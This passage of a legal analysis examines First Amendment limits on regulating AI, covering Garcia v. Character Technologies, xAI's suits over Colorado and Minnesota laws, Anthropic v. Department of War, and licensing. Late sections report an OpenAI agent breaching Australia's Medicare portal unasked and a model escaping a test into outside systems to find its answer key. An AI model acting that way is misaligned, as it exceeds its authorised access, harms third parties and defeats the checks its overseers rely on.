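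The law also doesn't always require a speaker to endorse everything it presents. In 1995 the Supreme Court held that the organisers of a Boston parade were speaking through it, even though they had no single message and had let in almost anyone who applied. But the organisers could look at a group's banner before admitting it, whereas a developer doesn't see a model's answer before the user does.

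So Salib is probably right about most answers but wrong about those a developer has deliberately shaped, which a politically motivated law would likely target.

Salib still gives AI output some protection as a tool for expression, like a loudspeaker, and adds that the First Amendment covers listening to speakers who have no rights themselves. Laws that regulate tools or listening face intermediate scrutiny or less. In his view, this leaves legislators "significant, but not limitless, discretion" over AI safety. Ohio could not require a model to praise the governor, for example, because a government can't use its control over a tool to favour its own opinions.

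Salib and Barthold therefore both think that readers have rights, and much of their disagreement is about how strong those rights are. Lamont's case supports Barthold, while *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972) is better for Salib. There, the Supreme Court recognised American academics' interest in hearing a Belgian Marxist they had invited to speak, but let the government refuse him entry. Barthold calls the case "a wash". It seems less relevant to chatbots than Lamont's, because courts defer heavily to the government on immigration and the academics could still read the man's books. But a person wrote Lamont's magazine, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether the right to receive ideas extends to text that no person wrote.

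### Garcia v. Character Technologies

One of the first judges asked to decide whether a chatbot's output is protected speech declined to do so. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son took his own life in 2024 after long conversations with a chatbot that imitated a character from *Game of Thrones*. She sued Character Technologies, the company that ran it, and argued among other things that the app was a defective product. The company asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case, arguing that the chatbot's output was speech that its users had a right to receive.

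Judge Anne Conway refused in May 2025, writing that she was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was speech at that stage. She agreed that the company could rely on its users' rights, but thought it had only compared its chatbot to video games and other expressive media, without explaining why "words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech". She also drew on Justice Barrett's doubts in *Moody*. She let the product claims go ahead so far as they concerned defects in the app rather than ideas it expressed.

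That left Character Technologies free to make a better argument later, but the case settled before any court gave a final answer. Barthold says Conway's ruling goes against "law and logic". The ruling does look odd beside the gun-file case, because a teenager reading a chatbot's messages plainly understands them, while Judge Krause could reasonably ask what a file for a 3D printer communicates to anyone.

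Treating the chatbot's messages as speech wouldn't necessarily have ended Garcia's lawsuit. The company would have had a serious defence to a claim that the chatbot should have said something different, but a claim that the company failed to check users' ages, for example, doesn't depend on what the chatbot said.

### Colorado's rules for Grok

A state can also influence a model's answers by regulating how its developer trains it. Colorado passed a law in 2024 that required developers of "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. The law counted a system as high-risk if it helped make important decisions, such as whom to hire or lend to.

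Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued to block Colorado's AI Act on 9 April 2026. In its complaint, xAI called developing an AI model an "expressive act" (JURIST, *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*). The company said the law would force it to change Grok's training, system prompts and answers (Baker Botts, *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date*). It also objected to having to "embed the state's preferred views into the very fabric of AI systems" (quoted in Bloomberg Law, *Elon Musk's xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law*, 2026).

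That would be a strong objection to a law about what Grok says on race or politics, but Colorado's law mainly regulated decisions. If a bank uses Juniper to screen loan applications and Juniper rejects people because of their race, the bank has discriminated, whether or not anyone reads what Juniper wrote. States have banned discrimination in lending and hiring for decades without violating the First Amendment. The law also exempted many chatbots that only answer questions, as long as their terms of use prohibited discriminatory content.

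The company had a better argument about one of the exceptions. Colorado's definition of discrimination excluded the use of AI to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. A developer could say that the state was taking one side in a political dispute and making companies build that side's view into their models.

No judge decided which description was right. The US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side, the Trump administration's first litigation against state regulation of AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*. On 27 April a magistrate judge approved an agreement that paused enforcement and had xAI wait for the state's final rules or a replacement law before fully arguing its case, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked*. The legislature then passed a replacement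 law. It removed many of the provisions xAI had challenged, so some or all of the claims might now be moot, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*.

A second lawsuit by xAI is directly about output. Minnesota banned AI tools that "nudify" people by adding realistic intimate body parts to a picture that didn't show them, with a penalty of $500,000 for each violation. xAI argues that the ban is content-based and so broad that it prohibits a lot of lawful expression. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, a judge refused to suspend the law in September 2026, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue and hadn't shown irreparable harm. The company has appealed. The ban applies because of what a picture shows, so Minnesota may eventually have to justify it under strict scrutiny. The state could point to the harm to the person in the picture,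 who is usually real and usually hasn't consented.

### Documents that set a model's values

Some developers write a document describing how they want a model to behave, then train the model to follow it. Anthropic calls its document a constitution. In *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, McMullan and Frazier (2026) argue that regulation could influence a model's values most through documents like this, but that rules about their contents raise First Amendment problems.

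Juniper's document is ordinary prose that people wrote to express what they value, so it's easier to call speech than weights or a training run are. If Ohio required the document to say that low taxes are good, the state would be compelling the company to express an opinion. But the document also affects what a machine does. Suppose Congress required any AI agent that controls power equipment to stop when its operator tells it to. The company might add a sentence to the document to comply, but the law would regulate the agent's behavior, and the company could write whatever it liked as long as the agent stopped when told to.

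McMullan and Frazier also describe growing federal interest in models' values. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. A government can set standards for what it buys, but it has less freedom to use its purchases to control what a company says elsewhere. In 2013 the Supreme Court held that the government couldn't require health charities to adopt a policy opposing prostitution as a condition of receiving federal money, because the condition affected what they said outside the funded programme.

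### Anthropic v. Department of War

The limits on the government as a customer were the subject of a major legal dispute in 2026. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, demanded permission to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused to give these up on 26 February 2026.

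The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk and told military contractors not to do business with it, even on unrelated work.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two different statutes. The company won the first case on 27 August, when the US District Court for the Northern District of California issued its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Judge Rita Lin held that the government had punished the company for its public statements about AI safety. In a memorandum, the department had complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The two restrictions had been in force for two years while officials praised Claude and gave the company a high security clearance. Lin accepted that the department could choose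 another supplier, but its measures went far beyond that.

A month later the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, ruled for the government by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy but found that the advocacy hadn't caused the designation, according to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). The department kept negotiating after Amodei published a long article in January calling for limits on AI weapons, and it acted only after he refused the contract term. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the statute didn't authorise the designation, so she didn't decide the First Amendment question.

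Katsas's chronology shows that the refusal mattered, but it doesn't rule out that the publicity mattered too. Lin's evidence about motive is more direct because it comes from the government's stated reasons. She was also reviewing broader measures, and a disagreement over one contract doesn't explain why a company that sells boots to the army should have to stop using Claude for its accounting.

Neither court decided whether Claude's design is speech. Guariglia (2026), in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, notes for EFF that Judge Lin left open whether a company's choices about the use of its technology are themselves protected. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, had asked her to say that they are. Berry, Bennett and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropic v. Department of War*, summarise the brief that Cato joined. Its signatories compare Anthropic to a newspaper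 editor because the company gives Claude editorial directions, and they say the Pentagon punished Anthropic for refusing to change them.

If Cato is right that Anthropic's refusal was protected expression, Katsas's finding that the refusal caused the designation would help Anthropic. But the theory fits the facts poorly. According to Lin's order, the two restrictions were purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't see how the department used Claude. A clause that forbids a customer to use a model for surveillance limits the customer's conduct, much like a car rental agreement that forbids racing. Cato's case would be far stronger if the Pentagon had demanded that Anthropic retrain Claude to defend the department's policies.

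Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing military functions, as Huamani reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Lin found no evidence that the company had tried this or planned to. Even if Anthropic had trained Claude not to steer a drone, that would be a choice about what a weapon does, and few judges would treat it like a newspaper's editorial decisions.

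Thomas Lee, a law professor at Fordham, would keep the Constitution out of such disputes. In an abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Lee on Constitutional Rights for Frontier AI Companies* (2026), he argues that a classified contractor's public campaign to control how the Pentagon uses its product isn't protected speech. Both courts rejected that argument. It is harder to dismiss his view that limits on military AI should come from Congress and voters rather than from companies' constitutional rights, since Congress can't undo a constitutional ruling.

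Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

### Opinions and bioweapon instructions

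When a government restricts a model's opinions, it usually fears that they will persuade people, which isn't a valid reason under the First Amendment. An Ohio law forbidding Juniper to argue that biological weapons should be legal would discriminate by viewpoint and almost certainly fail, even on Salib's theory. But if Ohio forbade developers to let a model operate laboratory equipment to make such a weapon, a court would apply the *O'Brien* test at most, because the danger wouldn't depend on anyone reading or believing anything.

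A rule against instructions is harder to classify. Suppose Ohio forbids companies to offer the public a model that gives step-by-step help in making a germ that could kill thousands of people. The state is worried about physical harm, but, as with SB 1047, that harm occurs only after somebody reads the model's explanation. A judge would also have to look at what an answer says to know whether it broke the law, which makes the rule content-based. After *Chiles v. Salazar*, Ohio couldn't avoid this by calling an explanation a "hazardous capability". But the rule doesn't favour any opinion, since it treats a terrorist and a vaccine researcher alike.

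Salib thinks effective safety laws have to restrict dangerous outputs directly. If those outputs are protected speech, he warns, the best versions of such laws would struggle. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), a state can punish someone for advocating crime only if the speaker intends to cause imminent lawbreaking and is likely to succeed. A person who needs a year to grow a germ isn't about to break the law in that sense. *Brandenburg*, however, was about a Ku Klux Klan leader's speech at a rally, and a laboratory protocol doesn't urge anybody to do anything. (Instructions can also lose protection when they are part of a crime.)

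A court that treated the answers as speech would probably apply strict scrutiny. Ohio's interest in preventing mass death is compelling, but it would be harder to prove that the rule is the least restrictive way to serve that interest. A developer would point out that the state doesn't restrict microbiology textbooks in libraries. Ohio would need evidence that a model helps more than a library does, perhaps from trials in which beginners using the model completed laboratory steps that beginners using a search engine could not. The developer might also argue that the state should control the sale of synthetic DNA instead. Ohio could answer that some sellers are abroad and that neither measure is enough alone.

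With that evidence, a narrow rule would probably survive. On Salib's theory it would face only intermediate scrutiny and survive more easily.

The company would be poorly placed to challenge the rule, because it could hardly present a recipe for anthrax as its editorial view and probably trains Juniper to refuse such requests already. A vaccine researcher who needs the answers for her work would have a better claim, but Ohio could address that claim by exempting laboratories it has vetted. If the rule also stopped Juniper from explaining how anthrax spreads, or from describing the letters that killed five Americans in 2001, Ohio would probably lose, because the rule would keep people from learning about public health and recent history.

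## When can a program or an AI agent be banned for what it does?

American law punishes people for making, keeping or sending certain files and programs, so code has no general immunity. Most of these offences require something besides the file, such as harm to a child, intent to cause damage, or a design with hardly any lawful use. Laws aimed at AI tools are harder to defend when they don't require any such additional element.

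### Offences that involve files and programs

In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Supreme Court let states ban the sale of sexual images of children even where the images weren't legally obscene. Making these images requires abusing a child, and the market for them encourages more abuse. That reasoning doesn't apply to wholly computer-made images, which involve no real child, so the Court could strike down the ban on them in *Ashcroft*. *Ashcroft* didn't cover pictures altered to show a real, identifiable child, and several appeals courts have since denied those pictures First Amendment protection because they also harm the child shown.

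Prosecutors rely on obscenity law when the children in sexual images are invented. In February 2025, a federal judge in Wisconsin let the government prosecute a man for producing obscene images of children with an AI image generator. But the judge dismissed a charge of possessing the images at home because of *Stanley v. Georgia*, and the government appealed.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law on hacking, punishes anyone who knowingly transmits a "program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally damages a computer without authorisation. Writing a virus and studying it at home doesn't meet that description, but an author who supplies criminals can be guilty of helping them. Taylor Huddleston, a programmer in Arkansas, wrote NanoCore, which let one person control another's computer remotely. IT departments use similar software every day, but Huddleston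 sold his on a hacking forum and admitted knowing that some buyers meant to break into computers with it. In 2018 a judge sentenced him to 33 months in prison.

The copyright law that the film studios used in *Corley* depends mainly on a tool's function. It forbids people to supply a tool if it is designed mainly to break copy protection, if it has little other commercial use, or if they market it for breaking copy protection. A supplier can break this rule without wanting anyone to copy a film illegally, but criminal penalties apply only to people who act wilfully and for profit.

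Since 1999 it has been a federal crime to teach someone how to make an explosive or a weapon of mass destruction if the teacher intends the lesson to be used in a violent federal crime, or knows that the particular student plans to use it that way. A chemistry lecturer who explains explosives to a class has neither that intent nor that knowledge, and so does not break this law. The Justice Department recommended limits like these in 1997 so that the law would comply with the First Amendment.

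These intent requirements make an AI law much easier to defend in court, but they also mean that it doesn't cover most developers. If a stranger commits a crime using nerve agent instructions from Juniper, Juniper's makers didn't intend the crime or know about him. Legislators who want to stop AI tools from causing harm therefore look for another basis for liability.

### Britain's ban on tools for making abuse images

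The United Kingdom's Crime and Policing Act, passed in spring 2026, makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "CSA (child sexual abuse) image-generator", with a maximum sentence of five years. The term covers any program or electronic information "made or adapted" for creating abuse images, which is wide enough to include model weights. The offence may not be in force yet, because new British offences often start only on a date that ministers set.

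The most important words are "made or adapted". Someone who retrains an open image model on pictures of abuse has adapted it for that purpose, but the company that released the original model has not, even if it could have guessed that someone would do this.

Even an honest developer that checks whether its model can produce abuse images may produce one, which is a crime. The government responded during the bill's passage by proposing a scheme to authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations to carry out such tests.

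### Minnesota's ban on nudification

Under Minnesota's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606*, anyone who owns or controls a website, program or other service must not "allow a user to access, download, or use" it to nudify a picture. The ban applies only if a reasonable person would believe that the added intimate body part belonged to the identifiable person in the picture. The penalty is up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use, and the person depicted can also sue for up to three times their losses.

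The ban exempts tools that require substantial technical or artistic skill, so it probably doesn't cover ordinary photo-editing software. But it applies even if the owner didn't know about the misuse or the person in the picture agreed to it.

In MPR News' *First Amendment questions at center of lawsuit against Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026), Jeff Kosseff, a First Amendment scholar at the University of Minnesota, called the ban "basically strict liability", meaning liability without fault. A company could owe half a million dollars for one image even if it had tried to stop users from making it. Kosseff thought this gave xAI strong arguments against the ban. A company facing such penalties might withdraw the whole tool, including its lawful uses. He also pointed out that the definition of an intimate part includes the inner thigh and that the ban can reach satire of public officials.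 Still, he thought Minnesota was in a stronger position than California, where a court had largely blocked a law on deceptive election images, because fake intimate pictures are easier to regulate than political speech.

In its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the Minnesota Attorney General's Office replied that xAI could not claim ignorance, since by its own account it had made over 70,000 reports to the national centre for missing and exploited children in 2026 alone, and that it could switch the feature off. The office added that other laws act only after someone has found an image, and that more than half of victims don't know who made the images of them. These are good reasons to regulate the tool as well as its users, but weaker reasons to penalise a company that has taken every reasonable precaution.

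Minnesota also argued that the ban regulates a tool's function and not the content of pictures, citing *Green*, where the appeals court in Washington, DC, compared circumvention tools to "lock picks for breaking into bookstores". But a lock pick works the same way whatever books are in the shop, while whether a picture violates Minnesota's ban depends on what it shows. Much of the harm also comes from people looking at the picture and recognising the victim. The state answers that the injury to her dignity happens as soon as the tool makes the picture, but a judge still has to look at the picture to know whether anyone broke the law.

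The state's lawyers said that the ban would not apply to a photograph of a competitive swimmer in a Speedo, but would apply if a tool altered a picture of a fully dressed man to show him in one. xAI had objected that the ban would stop people from using Grok to depict a politician as a satirical, shirtless strongman. The lawyers replied that obvious parody wouldn't be realistic enough for the ban to apply, and that people could make the picture with Photoshop anyway. The Photoshop option might not help satirists who don't know how to edit images.

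### Why intent and precise definitions matter

Minnesota has defended a law on intimate images before. In 2020 its supreme court upheld a 2016 law that made it a crime to share private sexual images without consent, as Masnick recounts in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit* (2026). The court applied strict scrutiny and relied on the law's precise definition of the images, its requirements that the sharing be intentional and without consent, and its seven exemptions for activities such as medical treatment, journalism and teaching.

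The nudification ban lacks the requirements about intent and consent, and its only exemption concerns the user's skill. In the 2020 decision, the court refused to create a new category of unprotected speech and upheld the law only because the legislature had drafted it narrowly. Minnesota's brief nevertheless cites that decision as showing that the First Amendment doesn't protect nonconsensual sexual images at all. The brief also cites the Third Circuit's gun-file decision as holding that code for printing guns isn't expressive, but Judge Krause did not decide that.

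With a precise definition, a company that wants to obey the law can tell which pictures are illegal. An intent or knowledge requirement protects it when a user gets past its safeguards. Without that requirement, its only safe course is to block far more than the law forbids, perhaps every edit that shows skin. The Supreme Court objected to the same effect on booksellers in *Smith v. California*.

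A court might uphold Minnesota's ban by reading it narrowly. Judges could interpret "allow" to require knowledge of the misuse, or at least a failure to take reasonable precautions, since a landlord doesn't usually "allow" what he has forbidden and tried to prevent. Only Minnesota's courts can settle what the statute means, but the federal judges could refer the question to the state's supreme court. The state's lawyers have suggested doing so for the definition of an intimate part.

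The federal courts have so far said little about whether the ban is lawful. Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend it on 31 July and again on 4 September. He wrote that xAI did not dispute the state's interest in curbing the images, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). He did not decide whether the ban violates the First Amendment, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026). The US Justice Department had backed xAI by then, as Constantin reported in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (2026).

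On 2 October the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, put the ban on hold while it considers xAI's appeal (MPR News, *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit*, 2026). The one-sentence order gave no reasons, so it reveals little about the judges' view of the First Amendment (Bot Mutiny, *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals*, 2026). In November, Kosseff wrote in *Musk’s Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI’s First Amendment* (2026) that the dispute might soon clarify some of the limits on regulating AI. In particular, the appeal may show what a company must know or intend before a state can hold it liable.

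A law on Britain's model would have a better chance in an American court, because it targets people who build or adapt a tool for abuse. It would still have to be reconciled with *Ashcroft* if it covered tools that depict only invented children. It would also miss most of the problem Minnesota wanted to address, since nobody needs a specially adapted tool if a general one works.

### Speech that is part of a crime

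When words are part of a crime, a state can sometimes punish them without passing strict scrutiny. The rule comes from *Giboney v. Empire Storage & Ice Co.* (1949). Ice sellers in Kansas City picketed a wholesaler to make it stop supplying sellers outside their union. Agreeing would have broken a Missouri law against restraints of trade. The picketing was peaceful, but the Supreme Court unanimously upheld an order to stop it because the picketers were using it to bring about an illegal agreement. The Court said that illegal conduct doesn't become protected just because people "initiated, evidenced, or carried out" part of it through language.

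A robber's note to a bank clerk is a simpler example. So is a false email that an AI agent sends to a hospital employee to get her password, if the person running the agent wants to defraud the hospital.

The main limit is that there must be a crime apart from the speech. If Ohio made it illegal to explain software flaws, it couldn't defend the law by arguing that each explanation is integral to the crime of explaining. In *United States v. Stevens* (2010), the Supreme Court refused to treat videos of animal cruelty as unprotected speech, although the cruelty itself was generally illegal. The Court called child abuse images a special case because the market for them is closely tied to the abuse.

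The connection between the words and the crime also has to be close. In *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* (2026), Tyler Tone, who works for the free-speech group FIRE, contrasts general bomb-making instructions with a guide that tells ISIS how to blow up a specific building in Washington. Tone also notes that one court let a lawsuit proceed against the publisher of a manual for contract killers. That case was unusual because the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the lawsuit, that it intended to help murderers, and AI developers are unlikely to make a similar concession.

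In *United States v. Hansen* (2023), an intent requirement saved a broadly worded law. Congress had made it a crime to "encourage" someone to live in the United States illegally. Read literally, the law could apply to a grandmother who tells her grandson she would love him to stay. The Supreme Court upheld it 7–2, but only by reading it as limited to people who intentionally solicit or help with a particular violation.

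In March 2026 the Supreme Court sent *Chiles v. Salazar*, the counselling case, back to the lower courts. Its decision makes it harder for states to avoid these requirements. A state can't turn a model's explanation into conduct by relabelling it, so the state must either identify a separate crime that the explanation helped to carry out or defend its law as a restriction on speech. But Chiles only talked with her clients, and nothing in the decision protects a person, or the operator of an agent, who does something besides talk.

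### One task in three forms

Suppose Juniper is good at programming as well as chemistry, and a man in Columbus wants patient records from a hospital whose booking software has a flaw. He could ask Juniper to explain the flaw, write a program that exploits it, or break in and bring him the records.

| What Juniper does | The man who asks | Juniper's developer |
|---|---|---|
| Explains the flaw | No hacking offence yet, though the request could prove his intent later | Probably not liable unless it knew of his plan and meant to help |
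| Writes the program | Guilty if he breaks in with it, and possibly of an attempt before that | No crime without knowledge and intent, but a legislature could require safeguards |
| Breaks into the hospital | Guilty as though he had done it himself | No crime without knowledge and intent, but possibly liable for damages if it was careless |

The explanation would have the strongest claim to protection. Security researchers publish accounts of software flaws so that people can repair them, and a ban on such accounts would restrict them because of their content. The man's plan changes his legal position but doesn't make the same explanation illegal for everyone else.

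The program is closer to the trading signals in *Vartuli*, because the man wants to run it and may not be able to read it. Courts would probably apply intermediate scrutiny to a law against supplying working attack programs if the law targeted what the programs do. Existing law would mostly not apply to Juniper's makers, who may have millions of users and no idea what this man is planning. Huddleston, by contrast, knew what his customers wanted and sold to them anyway.

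When Juniper breaks in, the developer has hardly any free-speech argument. Tone accepts this even though FIRE has argued that tools of knowledge production are inseparable from knowledge. He writes that the First Amendment "may recede" when liability targets what an AI system does. He also points out that the same model may answer questions and act as an agent, so the line between speech and conduct will fall within a single system. A legislature therefore has to describe the acts it wants to prevent, rather than classify Juniper as a speaker or a machine.

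Juniper isn't a legal person, so nobody can prosecute or sue it. That doesn't protect the man, who is in much the same position as a thief who trains a dog to steal. Under federal law, someone who wilfully causes an act that would be a crime if he did it himself is guilty of that crime, and prosecutors needn't show that whatever carried out the act was guilty too.

The developer's position depends more on what it knew. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a claim that Twitter had aided and abetted a terrorist attack by failing to remove terrorists from its site. The families complained mostly of what the Court called "passive nonfeasance", rather than anything Twitter had done to help. Juniper's makers could defend themselves the same way if they only failed to stop the man. Their position would be worse if the hospital had repeatedly warned them that people were using Juniper to attack it.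 Tone argues, though, that even repeated warnings shouldn't lead courts to impose a general duty on developers over what their models say.

The hospital would more likely sue for negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care. Courts have usually refused to make publishers pay for harmful information, as with the mushroom guide whose readers fell ill. They would have less reason to refuse over a break-in, because the damage wouldn't come from an idea that a reader had chosen to act on. The hospital would have to rely mainly on state law, because the federal hacking law lets some victims sue but rules out claims for the negligent design of software.

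### When nobody ordered the break-in

An agent may also break into a computer system without being asked to. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The Australian government didn't learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called its direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

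Freedom of speech would be no defence to a case like this, even in an American court, because entering a computer system without permission doesn't communicate anything. Prosecutors would have more trouble finding a person with the guilty mind that hacking offences require. Under Australia's federal criminal code, prosecutors generally have to prove that someone intended to cause the access and knew it was unauthorised. If no employee told the agent to get in or knew that it would, nobody had that intent and knowledge.

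Under Australian law, a prosecutor can also establish a company's intent by proving that its corporate culture encouraged or tolerated the offence. One unexpected breach would be weak evidence of such a culture, much weaker than a series of breaches that managers knew about and did little to prevent.

Negligence is a better fit because it depends on what precautions the company took rather than what the agent intended. Tone describes another OpenAI incident, in which a model broke out of an internal test and into other organisations' systems while looking for the test's answer key. OpenAI had reduced the model's safeguards to test its hacking abilities. That may have been sensible, but it also gave the company reason to contain the model especially well. In a negligence claim, a court would ask whether OpenAI's containment was good enough for the risk.

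A legislature could go further and make developers pay for any damage their agents do, however careful the developers were. American law has long applied this rule, called strict liability, to owners of wild animals such as tigers. Strict liability would be much easier to defend here than in Minnesota's ban, because a developer that stops its agents from breaking into computers isn't depriving anyone of lawful speech. Developers might also withdraw some useful agents. That is an objection to the policy, but courts would ask only whether the law was rational. The First Amendment problem would return if the same law made developers pay whenever following a model's advice harmed a user.

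### Punishing someone before the agent acts

Criminal law sometimes punishes people for possessing something before it causes harm. In the United States, a person can go to prison for possessing a biological agent of a type or quantity that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies, even if prosecutors can't prove a plan to use it. Many states also punish people for possessing burglary tools, but they usually require proof of an intent to burgle, because locksmiths own the same tools.

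An agent that can break into computers is more like the locksmith's tools than the germ. The hospital might run one against its own systems to find the flaw before the man in Columbus does. A law against possessing any such agent would make the hospital a criminal, but a law against agents "made or adapted" for unauthorised attacks would not. If someone removed Juniper's safeguards, trained it on ransomware and advertised it to gangs, prosecutors could use those acts to prove its purpose.

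Developers may also not know what their agents can do. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), Harold Staples was charged with possessing an unregistered machine gun because his rifle could fire automatically. He said it had never fired that way for him. The Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove he knew about the feature that made the gun illegal, partly because so many people own ordinary rifles innocently. Judges might interpret a ban on dangerous agents the same way, which would make a company that avoided testing its agent harder to convict than one that tested thoroughly. A legislature could prevent that by also punishing companies that deliberately avoid finding out what their agents can do.

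Endangerment offences are better suited to a company that means no harm. The Model Penal Code, which many state legislatures have drawn on, makes it a crime to recklessly put another person in danger of death or serious injury. Someone is reckless if he knows of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and ignores it. If Juniper's makers knew that their agent often attacked other systems and connected it to a hospital's network anyway, prosecutors might be able to charge them before any patient was harmed. The offence wouldn't cover an agent that was only likely to steal the answers to a test, because nobody would be in physical danger.

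A legislature could write a similar offence for serious damage to computer systems. It would be easiest to defend if it applied to running an agent without adequate containment, since that is when other people are exposed to the risk. An agent on an isolated computer endangers few people unless someone steals it. If the engineer only publishes a paper about how such an agent might work, punishing her would restrict information. The state would then need something like the federal bomb-making law, and would have to prove that she meant the paper to be used in a crime or knew that a particular reader planned to use it that way.

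## Can developers be made to get a licence or disclose information first?

The US government could probably require a licence before a developer releases a dangerous AI model, if Congress authorised the requirement and officials had to apply clear standards quickly. Making developers publish facts about their models is generally easier to defend, though courts approve disclosure rules less readily than they once did. Like the endangerment offences, both kinds of rule apply before anyone is hurt.

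### Permission to sell and permission to publish

Aircraft makers, drug companies and nuclear plant operators all need government approval before they can start. Mark and Scher use these approval systems as templates for regulating AI. A developer would have to show that its model is safe, and an agency would decide whether to allow its release. When an agency is too cautious about a drug, patients may die waiting for it, but people don't generally consider the delay censorship.

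Licences to publish have a worse history. England required a licence to print a book until 1695, and the Supreme Court has said that preventing such restraints was the First Amendment's chief purpose. When a censor is too cautious, the public can't judge the arguments he blocks. He may also be tempted to block criticism of the officials who employ him.

Juniper can order acetone, but people also use it to write opinion articles. If an agency refused it a licence because it broke into computers during tests, the student in Columbus couldn't use it to write about the fertiliser tax. That would be a genuine safety decision, but an official who disliked the politics of Juniper's answers could give the same reason for refusing.

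### A film, a newspaper rack and a park

In 1962 Ronald Freedman showed a film at his Baltimore cinema without first sending it to Maryland's board of censors. The state admitted that the board would have approved the film, but it prosecuted him anyway. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court unanimously threw out the conviction, because a cinema owner who disagreed with the board had to go to court himself and might wait months for an answer. The Court said that a state may require films to be submitted in advance only with these safeguards:

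1. Within a short, fixed period, the censor must either grant the licence or go to court to stop the film.
2. Any restraint before the court rules must only preserve the existing situation, and the court must rule promptly.
3. The censor must prove that the film is unprotected.

*City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing Co.* (1988) concerned a law in a Cleveland suburb that let the mayor decide who could put newspaper racks on the pavement, on any terms he thought "necessary and reasonable". The Plain Dealer challenged the law without applying for a permit. By four votes to three, the Supreme Court allowed the challenge and struck down the mayor's unlimited discretion. Such a challenge is allowed when a licensing law is connected closely enough to expression, or to conduct commonly associated with it, to pose a real and substantial threat of censorship. Building permits usually don't pose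 that threat, even though newspapers need buildings, but Lakewood's permits did, partly because publishers had to renew them every year and an editor might soften criticism of the mayor as the date approached.

The Court has been less demanding where officials don't judge what anyone says. In a 1990 case about licences for adult businesses in Dallas, three justices wrote that the city didn't have to be the one to go to court, and later courts have mostly followed them. In 2002 the Court held that Chicago could require permits for large events in its parks without *Freedman*'s procedures, because the rule applied regardless of the events' content. The city still needed standards clear enough for a court to check its decisions.

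A licence for AI models could resemble any of these. If it depended only on how well a company protected its weights from theft, it would be much like Chicago's permit. If officials read a model's answers and refused a licence because of them, they would be closer to Maryland's censors.

Mark and Scher expect a real scheme to involve both. They argue that safety tests target conduct, such as a model seeking power or deceiving its developer, but admit that a court might disagree because the tests mostly examine text. They also cite an experiment in which models trained to write insecure code became malicious in unrelated conversations. Training that a government requires for safety could likewise change what a model says about other subjects. They advise including four safeguards: clear standards, prompt decisions, court review, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. After the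 Dallas case, the law may not require the last of these, but including it would do little harm.

Vagle reaches a similar conclusion about weights, arguing that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections even while their status is unsettled. This is a sensible precaution. If courts later decide that weights are speech, a system without those protections could collapse after companies and regulators have come to depend on it. If they decide otherwise, the government will only have followed some procedures it could have skipped. Even with the protections, an agency that refused a licence because of a model's opinions would lose in court, however quickly it decided.

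### Which agency could issue the licences?

No federal agency has general authority to license AI models, according to Mark and Scher. Since 2022 the Supreme Court has required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency settles a question of major political or economic importance. Mark and Scher have no doubt that AI licensing is such a question, since private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024 alone. President Biden's 2023 order on AI relied on the Defense Production Act, a law for securing supplies that the military needs. Mark and Scher think the Act might allow the government to require developers to report large training runs, but not to stop a release.

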